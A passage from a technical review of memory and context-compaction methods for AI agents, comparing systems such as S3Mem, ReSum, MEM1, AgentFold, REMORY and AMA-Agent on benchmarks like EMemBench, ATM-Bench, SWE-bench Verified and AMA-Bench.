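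### Questions made from templates

The questions may also have suited S3Mem. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that makes questions from Crafter and Jericho, the two games in S3Mem's main results. An agent plays an episode while a program logs its actions, observations and the game state. The generator then lists notable events, such as the first, second and last time something happened, and uses them to fill in question templates. It has 39 templates for the text games and 37 for Crafter, plus questions that have no answer, and produces about 80 questions per episode. Because code computes each answer from the game state, the answer key should have few errors, which is an advantage over LoCoMo.

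One template produces questions about the action four steps before the agent first slept. S3Mem's cues can represent such a question exactly: the event is sleeping, the occurrence is the first, the offset is minus four and the requested field is the action. The categories in Su and colleagues' own tests (multi-hop, spatial, time, logical, adversarial and so on) also closely match those of EMemBench. A rule that parses a templated question only has to recover the values filled into the template.

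The scores suggest that this good fit between rules and questions matters. With the whole history available, Su and colleagues' program correctly answered all but one of the 402 Jericho questions. In EMemBench's text games, GPT-5.1 scored 49.7% with the whole episode in its prompt. People who had played the games themselves scored 65.6% with the log open and one minute per question, and 71.6% with three minutes. The episodes, question sets and scoring differ, so the Jericho and EMemBench results aren't directly comparable. But the gap is so large that the rule-based program probably benefits from the regular form of the questions.

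Li and colleagues can also have a model paraphrase some of the questions. To keep the answer the same, they discard any paraphrase that changes a number, a step or a game term. Hand-written rules rely on these words, so even the paraphrased questions would be fairly easy for the rules. The rewordings that Yang and colleagues tried on Trajectory Memory were a much harder test.

The good fit is less of a problem when the agent itself asks the questions. A developer can have the agent fill in the object, event, occurrence and offset directly, as it would for any other tool, so no rule has to interpret free text. The first version's results are most relevant to this kind of memory.

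EMemBench also shows how other memory systems do on game logs when a language model writes the answers.

| Model, text games | Whole episode in the prompt | A-MEM | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7% | 49.9% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.8% | 51.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 51.9% | 41.4% |

A-MEM raised the two open models' scores by 7 to 11 points but barely changed GPT-5.1's. In these tests, each agent answered questions about its own episode. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play one episode of each game and tested all the methods on those logs. Putting the whole episode in the prompt had an advantage on those logs, while the memory systems did relatively better on the agents' own episodes.

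Mem0 again has a weakness that the overall scores don't show. With GPT-5.1, it answered 92.1% of the adversarial questions correctly but only 8.7% of the multi-hop ones. Summaries showed the same pattern in Su and colleagues' tests. The adversarial questions have no answer in the stored history, so a memory that finds nothing always gets them right.

The difference between conversations and logs is clearest on questions about time. On LoCoMo, memory systems raised the accuracy of Qwen-family models on these questions by 17 to 35 points, compared with putting the history in the prompt. On EMemBench, the same methods lowered it by 7 to 14 points. Li and colleagues think that compression and imperfect retrieval blur the order of individual steps. They also inspected wrong answers and found many cases in which the agent missed the anchor step and declared the question unanswerable, and others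 in which it left events out of a count. So S3Mem's anchors address a real problem, even if the first version tested them on unusually convenient questions.

### Questions that people wrote

*According to Me* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATM-Bench, which is built from about four years of real personal records: 6,741 emails, 3,759 images and 533 videos. People wrote the 1,038 questions and answers without templates and marked the evidence for each. One question asks for the total cost of a user's hotels when some booking emails disagree with the final invoices. The questions often contain personal references, such as the name of a pet that can be identified only from an email.

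Su and colleagues also ran the first version of S3Mem on ATM-Bench to test transfer. It scored 66.1%, behind two rival methods with 68.2% and 69.6%, but used about a quarter of their tokens or fewer. The other results also show a large, reliable saving in tokens and little or no lead in accuracy.

Mei and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for event fields than S3Mem's, because they change only the format of the records. In one version, each record is a sentence or two, such as a description of watching ice hockey at an arena on a given date. In the other, the same information is in fields for time, location, entities, visible text and tags. In both, ordinary embedding search returns ten records and Qwen3-VL-8B writes the answers.

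Records with fields raised plain RAG's score from 42.0 to 51.0 and the share of the evidence found in the top ten results from 61.8% to 68.7%. The same change raised HippoRAG 2's score from 42.9 to 47.7. Fields also helped when the model was given exactly the right records. Its score was then 77.8 with fields and 70.0 with descriptions. On a harder set of questions, which need an average of 6.3 records each, it scored 47.3 with fields and 25.6 with descriptions.

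Links between records didn't help in the same way. A-MEM scored 44.8 with its links and 46.1 without them, and building the linked version took 12.6 hours instead of 1.2. (These scores combine exact match for numbers, overlap for lists and a model judge for open questions, so they can't be set beside Su and colleagues' figures.)

Fields help less when the search misses most of the evidence. On the harder questions, they raised plain RAG's score only from 14.1 to 16.3, because the top ten results contained just 38% of the evidence, up from 34%. An evidence-chain search should help with tasks like finding six scattered records about one trip, but S3Mem's lower score on ATM-Bench gives no sign that its rules transferred. Mei and colleagues compared the two formats only with the 8-billion-parameter model, so it is also unclear how much the format matters to stronger reader models.

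### The revised version

The revised paper addresses several of these problems. Su and colleagues adopt the trained router and the single set of fields, and the same language model now writes the answers from the selected records for every method. The main evaluation now uses three public benchmarks: LoCoMo, the visual games of EMemBench, and AMA-Bench.

S3Mem was not the most accurate method in this evaluation. In the revised paper, Su and colleagues claim that it offers a better trade-off between scores and evidence tokens, with the clearest gains on questions about particular events, states, times, causes and sources. They acknowledge that a broader graph search or a larger context works better for some questions that need wide recall or a general view of a long trajectory. The evidence token count leaves out the computation needed to write the records. That computation matters more than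 before because a language model now writes every record, whereas the first version built the store for a whole Crafter episode in about a third of a second.

Two examples from the visual games show how the compact evidence helps the reader measure intervals and count events. One question asks how many steps passed between the agent's water first dropping below 3 and its health first falling to 2 or lower. S3Mem selects the records for steps 147 and 162, so the reader only has to subtract to get 15. Another asks how many times something attacked the agent. S3Mem passes on each attack as a separate record, so the reader can count all six, while a summary might merge them into "the agent was attacked repeatedly".

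However, the visual games share a source with the router's training data, since Crafter also supplied 1,209 of the labelled examples. LoCoMo and AMA-Bench are better tests of whether the router works on other data.

On EMemBench's text games, S3Mem was the best method with two of the three readers tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Gemini 3 Flash. With the third, GLM-5.1, it was close behind the strongest method, and HippoRAG also did well but used more evidence. This is an improvement on the first version, whose advantage disappeared with a generic answering program.

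The revision provides less evidence about anchors than the first version did. In its ablation, full records again outperform plain chunks and events or objects alone, but this tests the records' fields and doesn't measure how much the router's anchor and edge scores contribute. Su and colleagues list experiments that would measure this, such as removing the anchor scores or selecting records by support score alone. They write that without such results, the need for these parts is a design motivation and hasn't been established by experiment. The best measurement of what anchors add is therefore still from the first version, where removing them lowered scores by 10 points on Crafter and 12 on Jericho, with a rule-based program writing the answers.

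## What is lost when the history is summarised?

In Su and colleagues' tests, summaries led to correct answers on only a quarter of the Jericho questions. Yet summarising is standard in coding agents, and it often leaves them about as reliable at finishing tasks as agents that keep their whole history. Finishing a task requires different information from the history than answering questions about how the task went.

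### How compaction works

Compaction usually starts when the history nears the limit of the context window. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions, found that 9.7% of sessions had at least one compaction, and that these averaged 3.7 compactions each. The share was 18.4% for OpenAI's Codex and 4.5% for Claude, which has a longer context window. Some programs compact earlier because models make poorer use of a very full context, a problem that *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls context rot.

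Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, describe a version that counts steps. With their settings, it works like this:

1. The program waits until 31 steps have accumulated since the last summary.
2. It sends the oldest 21 of them to a model, with the previous summary and a prompt.
3. The model writes a new summary that replaces the old one.
4. The program rebuilds the agent's context from the original instructions, the new summary and the last 10 steps word for word.
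5. After another 21 steps, the program does the same again.

The context therefore repeatedly grows and shrinks, but never exceeds a certain size. The model is prompted to record the user's requirements, what is finished, what remains and the current state. For code, it is also prompted to record file paths, failing tests, edits, dependencies and the state of the repository, and to skip details irrelevant to the task.

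The prompt has no heading for what a file contained before an edit, so the summary would probably still omit what the invoice agent's user asks for at step 600.

### The lab log in one sentence

A model might summarise the ten steps in the laboratory as "The agent heated a full flask at the lab bench and fetched a thermometer from the storeroom." A reader could still work out the following from that sentence.

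| Question | Answer in the log | Answer from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent go to the storeroom? | to get a thermometer | the same |
| What state is the flask in? | full and hot | the same |
| When did the agent take the thermometer? | step 9 | unknown |
| What did it do on its second visit to the lab bench? | heated the flask | unclear, since the summary doesn't separate the visits |
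| Where was it two steps after that visit? | storeroom | unknown |
| How many times did it visit the lab bench? | three | apparently once |

The summary answers the storeroom question better than similarity search did because it puts the trip and its purpose in the same sentence. The count is the most dangerous case because the reader gets a wrong number instead of seeing that information is missing.

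A longer summary could list all three visits, but the writer would need a reason to think that visits matter. *Context Compaction Theory* formalises this problem as a game in which an algorithm writes a message of limited length and someone must then answer a query from that message.

### Continuing the task and looking back

A summary is easier to write when the agent only needs it to continue its current task. The writer knows the task, so it can judge what matters, and the current state is usually much smaller than the history that led to it. The agent can also recover many omitted details from its surroundings, for example by reopening a file.

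*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested how compaction affects leading models on long tasks. Compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference to the performance of the two models with million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the smallest window, did worse on PaperBench when it compacted earlier and, less clearly, on PostTrainBench. The paper attributes the good results partly to the tests, where the objective never changes and the agent's progress stays on disk.

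Some information exists only in the history. On ProgramBench, the first summary dropped on average about a third of the task's rules against cheating, and later summaries dropped more. An agent can finish a task without these rules, so a test that only checks the finished program may not detect the loss. Lindenbauer and colleagues keep the original instructions whole, which preserves rules given at the start but not one that a user adds later, say at step 150.

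*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) argues that compression becomes a disadvantage when an agent with a limited number of steps must use some of them to recover dropped information. A task completion score doesn't reflect this extra work unless the agent runs out of steps before finishing.

Questions about the past are harder to answer because the agent's environment shows only its current state. The invoice agent can reopen defaults.json, but unless the project has version control, it will see only the latest contents. A summary may also leave out the answer, because its writer, like the writer of event records, doesn't know what questions will come later.

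### Summaries of summaries

When a model repeatedly rewrites its whole summary, a detail from step 1 is lost if any rewrite omits it. *AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this risk by assuming a 1% chance of losing a given detail at each rewrite. The detail then has a $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ chance of surviving 100 rewrites and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

That arithmetic applies to systems that rewrite the summary at every step. With the schedule above, a 400-step run involves only 18 summaries, so a detail with a 1% chance of being lost in each one has an 83% chance of surviving them all. But the 1% is a guess, and the ProgramBench result suggests that the first summary alone can remove far more.

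*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises a web-search agent's history only when its context window is nearly full, so summaries are rare. A separate model summarises the whole history, and the agent restarts with only the question and the summary. The prompt tells the model to leave out anything uncertain or unclear, which makes invented details less likely but could also remove a half-confirmed lead that the agent was about to check.

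BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. A 30-billion-parameter agent limited to 32,000 tokens answered 12.8% of them correctly when it kept its whole history and failed any question that filled the window. Keeping only the latest 22,000 tokens when the window filled gave 10.3%. With ReSum, the agent scored 16.0% using a summariser trained for the job, but 12.2% using the same model before that training, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the summaries.

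Much of ReSum's gain comes from having room for more searches. With a stronger agent, its lead over keeping the full history fell from 6.8 points with a 32,000-token window to 2.3 points with a 128,000-token window. The comparison doesn't measure how much the agent remembers, because an agent can search again for a finding it has lost.

### Learning what to keep

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to rewrite its memory at every step. The model writes an internal state, which mixes notes with reasoning, and then a search query. When the result arrives, the model writes a new state from the old state, the query and the result, and the program deletes the older text. The training uses reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, so a model that discards a needed fact tends to receive a lower reward.

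MEM1, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on prompts that combined two questions and tested on up to 16. With 16, it answered 1.97 correctly on average, while a 14-billion-parameter model without this training answered 0.57 using the full history. MEM1's context peaked at about 1,040 tokens, compared with 3,840 for the larger model. The relative gain is large, but MEM1 still got most of the questions wrong. It answered 1.87 correctly out of eight, so doubling the number of questions added only 0.10 correct answers. The compact state or the limit of 20 turns may explain this.

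MEM1's training is important. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-4o scored 25.5 with its full history and 13.8 with MEM1's prompt and deletions but no training. The trained MEM1 model scored 70.9, about the same as a specially trained model that was nearly twice as large and used almost three times as many tokens at its peak.

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to long documents. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and after each chunk overwrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens. Its 14-billion-parameter version answered 80.5% of questions about 7,000-token documents and 71.1% about documents of 3.5 million tokens, which require about 700 rewrites. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of losing a fact, a fact from the middle of the longer documents would have a 3% chance of surviving the remaining 350 or so rewrites.

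MemAgent loses so little because the model has the question while it reads and can therefore discard almost everything except what helps answer it. An agent that records its own history normally doesn't know what it will be asked later, so MemAgent's accuracy is a poor guide to how well that agent's summaries will preserve its history.

### Folding at several scales

AgentFold avoids rewriting everything by letting the model choose, at each step, whether to condense the latest step into a separate short note or merge it with several earlier notes into one. Each note is labelled with the steps it covers. For example, after a failed search from step 6 to step 16, the agent replaced the notes on those 11 steps with one conclusion and tried another direction. Notes that the model doesn't merge stay as they are, so they don't lose more information at each step.

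In the lab log, the agent might merge steps 3 to 7 into "heated a full flask at the bench" and keep step 8 as "went to the storeroom", which would still link the storeroom to step 8. If the agent later merged steps 8 to 10 into "fetched a thermometer", the storeroom would disappear from the notes.

Ye and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to fold its history in this way. Over 100 turns, its context grew from about 3,500 tokens to 7,000, which was 92% smaller than the context of an agent that kept everything. It scored 36.2% on BrowseComp, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 at 30.0% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 49.7%. These models had different training, so the scores don't show how much folding helped.

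*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to fold finished branches of its work. With 32,000 active tokens, the agent scored 62.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and 58.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software fixes, and beat baselines that had a 327,000-token window.

### Gists that point back to the source

The systems above work from the shortened history. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ReadAgent, which keeps the original text and uses summaries to find the right part of it. A model divides a document into pages at natural breaks and shortens each page into a gist with its page number. To answer a question, it reads all the gists, chooses pages to reopen, and answers from those pages and the remaining gists.

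They tested it on 2,086 multiple-choice questions about articles averaging 4,122 words. The gists averaged 650 words.

| What the model reads | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gists only | 77.5% |
| Four pages chosen by BM25 | 84.4% |
| Full article | 85.8% |
| Gists and up to six reopened pages | 86.9% |

Accuracy was about eight points lower with gists alone than with the full article, and letting the model reopen pages recovered all of that loss. As Lee and colleagues enlarged the pages and compressed them more heavily, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 74.0% with gists alone, but only from 86.8% to 85.7% when the model could reopen pages.

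These tests used an older model with an 8,000-token window and articles much shorter than an agent's log. Looking up pages also has the same limit as provenance pointers, because the model reopens a page only if its gist looks relevant.

### Deleting tool outputs

In preliminary tests by Lindenbauer and colleagues, tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in a coding agent's average step. They therefore compared summaries with observation masking, which keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but replaces tool outputs more than 10 steps old with a placeholder, such as a note that eight lines were omitted.

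The study ran SWE-agent on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with five model configurations. Each cell shows the share of tasks solved and the cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
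| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking was the cheapest method in four of the five configurations and solved about as many tasks as summaries did. Most of the differences in tasks solved are too small to mean much. The exception is Gemini with thinking, where masking lowered the solve rate by 4 points and summaries lowered it by 9, so shortening the history can hurt performance.

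Summaries saved less money than expected, partly because agents with summaries took more steps. Gemini with thinking turned off averaged 52 steps with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can hide signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop. Writing the summaries also accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost.

In OpenHands, another coding program, the 10-step window lowered performance drastically, and masking matched summaries only with a better-tuned window. Masking also only slows the growth of the history, because reasoning and actions still accumulate. Masking outputs first and summarising only after a much longer stretch cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone, though this was tested on only 50 tasks.

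Masking and summarising lose different information. Masking would keep the invoice agent's actions in order, so a reader could still count its edits or find the first change to defaults.json. But it would remove the tool output at step 213 that contained the file's original contents, so the reader couldn't recover them unless the program also kept the raw log.

Anthropic's 2025 announcement *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes context editing, a related feature that deletes old tool calls and their results as the context nears its limit. It can therefore remove the record of an action as well as its output. On Anthropic's internal search tasks, context editing alone improved performance by 29%, and adding a tool for saving notes to files raised the gain to 39%. In a test with 100 turns of web search, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents complete work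 that would otherwise have failed when the context ran out. The announcement doesn't give the underlying scores, so the gains are hard to compare with other results.

### Learning what the summary leaves out

*REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the written summary and adds a second, learned record of the same history. A neural network reads the history and the summary and produces up to 4,096 vectors, which the program places after the summary. The agent's model processes these vectors as it does words, but they don't correspond to words and people can't read them.

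The network is trained in two stages while the agent's model stays fixed. It first learns to produce vectors from which the model can repeat a passage. Then one copy of the model receives the full history, another receives the summary and the vectors, and the network learns to make the second copy's predictions of the next response match the first's. The vectors are meant to supply whatever the next decisions need that the summary lacks, without anyone having to list the missing facts.

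The first test used SummHay, a benchmark in which a model must report findings from a large set of documents and cite their sources. Coverage measures how many of the findings the answer includes, and citation F1 measures how well it attributes them.

| What the model receives | Positions in context | Coverage | Citation F1 | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 96,872 | 72.5 | 56.6 | 43.4 |
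| Summary | 1,393 | 67.6 | 57.0 | 39.8 |
| Summary and learned vectors | 5,024 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 43.4 |

Using the same additional space for more summary text brought no gain. The vectors mainly helped the model link findings to their sources. Coverage barely changed, so most of the facts the summary had lost were not recovered.

The gains on agent tasks were larger. With Qwen3.8-27B, adding the vectors raised the average score over five runs from 35.5 to 45.3 on AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, and from 33.4 to 41.0 on the professional tasks of JobBench. On BrowseComp, Qwen's score rose from 74.0 to 77.0 and that of the larger GLM-5.3-Flash from 84.9 to 89.0. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Qwen's score rose from 71.9 to 76.4 and GLM's from 84.3 to 87.6. Those last gains amount to only three or four of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and each setting had one run.

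On these last two benchmarks, agents with the vectors also got identical outputs from the same tool 18% to 30% less often and had 25% to 50% fewer tool errors. This fits the idea that agents with only a summary repeat work they have already done. Generation cost fell in every comparison except JobBench, but the figures exclude the cost of running the memory network.

REMORY is better suited to continuing a task than to answering exact questions. Xia and colleagues trained it to predict the next response. In both settings, the agents could still retrieve exact records from an archive. In one case, a summary recorded an error and the name of a backup file but omitted the edits that had caused the problem. The agent reread the files and repaired the code, but Xia and colleagues can't tell which of the missing details, if any, the agent got from the vectors.

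### When a summary is enough

A summary is usually enough for a coding agent whose files contain its progress and whose next step depends on the current state. Summarising can roughly halve the cost of a long task, as it did in three of Lindenbauer and colleagues' five configurations. It needs one extra model call for every 21 steps, whereas a store of event units often needs at least one for every step or episode. Summaries save little on short runs. Qwen3-32B with thinking typically finished within about 15 steps, before the first summary was due, and its cost didn't change.

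Summaries are a poor choice when someone may later ask about order, counts or earlier states, or when a rule appears only in the history. A program can keep such rules outside the summary so that rewriting it doesn't remove them. It can also save the raw log and label each part of the summary with the numbers of the steps it covers. AgentFold's labels already contain those numbers, so they could serve as links to the original steps with little extra storage beyond the log.

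## Which memories hold up on real agent trajectories?

Much of the evidence so far comes from conversations, games and template questions. AMA-Bench (Zhao et al., ICML 2026) consists mainly of questions that people wrote about the logs of working agents. With Qwen3-32B answering the questions in every case, none of the 15 existing retrieval and memory systems tested did as well as giving the model as much of the log as fit in its context window. Only AMA-Agent, which Zhao and colleagues built themselves, did better.

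### What the benchmark contains

The main part has 2,496 questions about 208 trajectories, 12 for each. The trajectories cover six kinds of task.

| Task | Who acted | Trajectories | Average steps | Average tokens | Longest, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51 | 22 | 6,049 | 10,718 |
| Software fixes | Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | 103 | 19,296 | 28,615 |
| Web tasks | GPT-4.1 | 31 | 25 | 34,265 | 166,260 |
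| Games | GPT-5.1, with rules for one game | 30 | 150 | 14,909 | 33,360 |
| Simulated household | expert demonstrations | 30 | 130 | 26,306 | 60,717 |
| Open-ended questions with tools | GPT-5 | 30 | 41 | 288,651 | 996,826 |

The overall average is 57,506 tokens, but it falls to about 18,500 without the open-ended questions, so many of these histories are short. The counts may be too low for software, though. Yang and colleagues gave their reader about 28,000 tokens of log and had to cut every software trajectory to fit.

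Graduate-level annotators who had done research on agents wrote the questions, and a second annotator checked them. In a sample of 720 questions, 72% needed evidence from more than one step, and the average was 3.4 steps.

The questions test four abilities. The examples below come from a web agent asked to star the eight most-starred projects on GitLab, a site for hosting code. It failed, partly because it typed new search words without clearing the old ones.

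| Ability | Questions | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 839 | When did the page title first show the run-together search words, and why? | Step 15, because step 14 added text to an uncleared box |
| Causal inference | 596 | Why couldn't a keyword search reproduce the "most stars" order? | Search only matches text, and the order exists only on the Explore page |
| State updating | 647 | How did the number of user results change between steps 14 and 21? | From 0 to 1 |
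| State abstraction | 414 | Which loop near the end was redundant? | Steps 26 and 29 clicked the same link with no change in between |

A second, synthetic part has 1,200 questions about BabyAI (a grid world) and TextWorld (a collection of text adventures), with 240 at each of five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. A program builds each world and has access to its true state at every step, so it can compute the answers. It can also make the agent take random actions or make the observations wordier.

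Some of the synthetic questions are poor. One asks which object went out of view after a certain step, and the answer key gives ". Walls border the area", a fragment of the observation text. Another states that the agent is carrying nothing and asks whether it can drop something, which can be answered without memory.

### Why memory made for conversation fails on logs

Action logs are hard for a memory designed for conversation because their events are causally ordered, their text is machine-generated and they contain no small talk. The agent in the lab log can only heat a full flask after filling it, so a record that keeps both actions but not their order loses part of what happened. One character can matter in a table or an identifier. When the memory system merges forty similar test runs, it makes a later count wrong and may lose the only failure.

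Zhao and colleagues gave Mem0, which extracts facts from chats, a short text in which John introduces himself. It extracted four facts: his name, his job, his dog and his liking for pizza. It extracted nothing from 15 steps of a household log in which the agent looks around a room, goes to "toilet 1" and sees "soapbottle 2". They attribute this to Mem0's extraction prompt, which looks for stable facts and treats such identifiers as noise. They also found that storing the raw text in Mem0 without the extraction step improved its results on trajectories.

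### Existing systems against the whole history

Every system in this comparison used Qwen3-32B as its base model, and the same model judged the answers.

| Method | What the reader receives | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AMA-Agent | graph entries, with further searches if needed | 57.2% |
| Whole history | the log, cut to fit the window | 51.8% |
| EMem | entries from a hierarchical memory | 46.1% |
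| MemoRAG | three original passages | 46.1% |
| HippoRAG 2 | five original passages | 44.8% |
| Embedding retrieval | original chunks | 42.3% |
| BM25 | original chunks | 34.4% |
| MemoryBank | summaries of chunks | 34.0% |
| MemGPT | original text that the model searches for | 33.0% |
| A-MEM | linked notes | 31.9% |
| MemAgent | one running summary | 27.7% |
| Mem0 | extracted facts | 21.0% |
| MEM1 | one running summary | 12.3% |

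(EMem's scores on the four abilities imply an average nearer 44.7%, so it was probably not level with MemoRAG.)

Systems that return original passages mostly did better than systems that return rewritten text. MemoRAG uses a small model to compress the whole log and write search cues from the result, but it gives the reader the original passages.

The lowest scores are about the same as the score with no memory. When Yang and colleagues gave the same reader only the question, it answered 21.9% correctly overall and 28.5% on questions about causes, where general knowledge helps. Their settings were more generous than the original ones, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the original scores. But in their own run, Mem0 scored 24.3%, only 2.4 points above the question-only result.

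The comparison is somewhat unfair to MEM1 and MemAgent. Both got their good results with reinforcement learning, and MemAgent also had the question while it read. Here Qwen3-32B wrote the running summaries, apparently without that training and before any question arrived. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the trained models would do.

AMA-Agent scores 5.4 points higher overall than using the whole history. Its lead is under one point on recall (62.4% against 61.5%) but about 10 points on causal inference and state abstraction. The whole history scores higher on F1, which counts shared words, at 35.5 against 29.9. F1 is a poor measure for free text, so this is only weak evidence against AMA-Agent.

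The whole-history baseline was also weaker than its name suggests. Qwen3-32B had a window of 32,768 tokens, with about 4,000 reserved for the answer. If a log didn't fit in the rest, the program dropped its middle. On the synthetic questions, the baseline's accuracy fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent's stayed steady up to 128,000. But at 128,000 tokens, the baseline model received only the first 11% and the last 11% of the log, and about 80% of the evidence for these questions is in the middle three fifths. The drop therefore shows the effect of deleting the middle of a log and doesn't indicate how a model would perform with the whole log in its window.

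### Does the loss come from writing or from retrieval?

In the terms introduced earlier, a wrong answer can come from Build, Retrieve or the reader. Zhao and colleagues separated them with BabyAI questions, for which they know exactly which steps contain the evidence. They compared three conditions:

1. The reader gets the needed steps in their original form.
2. The memory system writes its records from only those steps, and the reader gets the records.
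3. The system works normally, writing a memory of the whole log and retrieving from it.

In one example, the question is which object the agent can no longer see after step 1. The original observations list a yellow box, a purple box and a green ball at step 0, and only the yellow box and the green ball at step 1. In the first condition, the reader compares the two lists. In the second, it gets a note that the purple box is no longer visible. In the third, the system has to find that note among all the others.

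| System | Needed steps | Memory of those steps | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| MEM1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| A-MEM | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

MemoryBank lost 41% of its score when writing memories and almost nothing afterwards. HippoRAG 2 lost 20% when writing memories, then 43% of what remained in the full system, where it also has to retrieve them. To improve these systems, developers should change what MemoryBank stores and how HippoRAG 2 searches.

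The third condition doesn't isolate retrieval perfectly. MEM1 has no retrieval step, because the reader gets its entire memory, but its score still fell from 29% to 20%, probably because a fixed-size memory holds less about each step when it covers hundreds of steps. Some of the other systems' final losses could have the same cause.

The first column is more worrying because the reader got more than half of the questions wrong even when given exactly the right steps and nothing else. Some of these errors may be due to answer keys like the one about the walls, but better memory can't fix any of them.

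### How AMA-Agent works

AMA-Agent is designed to lose less information in both stages. To write memory, a language model reads each action with the observations immediately before and after it, and extracts the objects and states that matter and the dependencies between them. These form a causality graph whose nodes are states. Directed edges link a state to the one it led to, and undirected edges link states to the objects they involve. AMA-Agent also stores an embedding of each node.

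The model is supposed to ignore page layout and similar clutter. For a web task about the birds in a BBC Earth video, the graph contains the video, the penguins, the search page and the final report, but no page elements. The model is also instructed to copy commands, file paths, numbers and error messages exactly, which preserves details that ordinary summaries tend to lose.

To answer a question, the program fetches the five nodes closest to it by embedding. The model then decides whether these are enough. If they aren't, it has two tools:

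- Graph search fetches the neighbours of a node. The model names a step and how many steps before and after it to include.
- Keyword search lets the model write a short Python program that runs over the original log, to find exact words or to count.

Both tools suit the lab log. To find where the agent was two steps after its second visit to the bench, the model would first retrieve five nodes, which would probably include steps 2, 6 and 10. It could then request step 6 and the two steps after it, and find that the agent was in the storeroom. To count the visits, the model must use the Python tool, because the prompt forbids counting from the retrieved nodes, which are a sample and would give too low a number.

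Judging by the published prompts, the graph seems less causal than its name suggests. The writing prompt has fields for each key step, such as action, result and change, but none for a cause, and the graph search looks up steps by number. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping exact details in order and being able to check adjacent steps.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the graph with an ordinary embedding index of the log, accuracy fell from 57% to 43%. When they removed the tools instead, it fell to 44%. In a sample of 200 questions, the model had used graph search for 10% and keyword search for 23.5%. If those rates hold throughout, the tools would have to correct the answer on roughly four in ten of the questions where the model used them to account for the 13-point drop. That is a lot, but possible for questions that ask for counts.

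The 43% is harder to explain. It is almost the same as the 42.3% for plain embedding retrieval, as if the tools added nothing without the graph. But keyword search runs over the original log and shouldn't need the graph. The model may have judged the plain chunks sufficient when they weren't, and so rarely used the tool.

AMA-Agent took 8.5 seconds per trajectory, including 6.8 to build the graph. HippoRAG 2 took 12.1 and Mem0 2.9.

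### A larger reader or a better memory?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that memory design limits performance more than the base model does. Replacing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B improved scores by 3.8 points on average, while the choice of memory system changed them by as much as 45 points.

That range runs from AMA-Agent down to MEM1, which did worse than a reader with no memory. The spread among reasonable systems is much smaller. The small average gain combines improvements for some methods with losses for others. With the larger model, reading the whole history improved by 10.7 points, from 41.1% to 51.8%, and AMA-Agent improved by 8. A larger model can't use details that the memory has discarded, and A-MEM and Mem0 got worse by about 3 and 7 points.

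Still stronger models scored much higher. With the whole history, GPT-5 mini scored 67.8% and GPT 5.2 scored 72.3%, 15 points above AMA-Agent with Qwen3-32B. Both GPT models have windows of 400,000 tokens, but window size alone doesn't explain their scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a window of over a million tokens, scored 51.7%. Qwen2.5-14B, with a million-token window, scored 46.4%, about the same as Qwen3-14B, which scored 46.6% with a window of 32,768.

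So on these logs a strong reader without any memory system beat a weak reader with the best one. The published comparison doesn't include GPT 5.2 with AMA-Agent on the real logs, so it doesn't show whether AMA-Agent would improve that model too.

### Later scores

Zhao and colleagues tested their own system against baselines they had set up themselves, which is normal but leaves room for doubt. Several other groups have since run the benchmark. They include Zhao, Chen and colleagues (a different Zhao), who developed MESA, and Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), whose *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* presents VISTA, a layer that shows an agent how large each part of its context is and lets it archive and restore parts exactly.

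| Method | Original, Qwen3-32B | MESA group, Qwen3-32B | MESA group, Gemma-4-31B | Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Agent | 57.2% | 56.6% | 63.0% | – | 75.3% |
| Whole history | 51.8% | 52.6% | 62.5% | 65.0% | – |
| EMem | 46.1% | 41.5% | 58.0% | – | 65.1% |
| BM25 | 34.4% | 38.5% | 28.3% | 46.1% | 57.5% |
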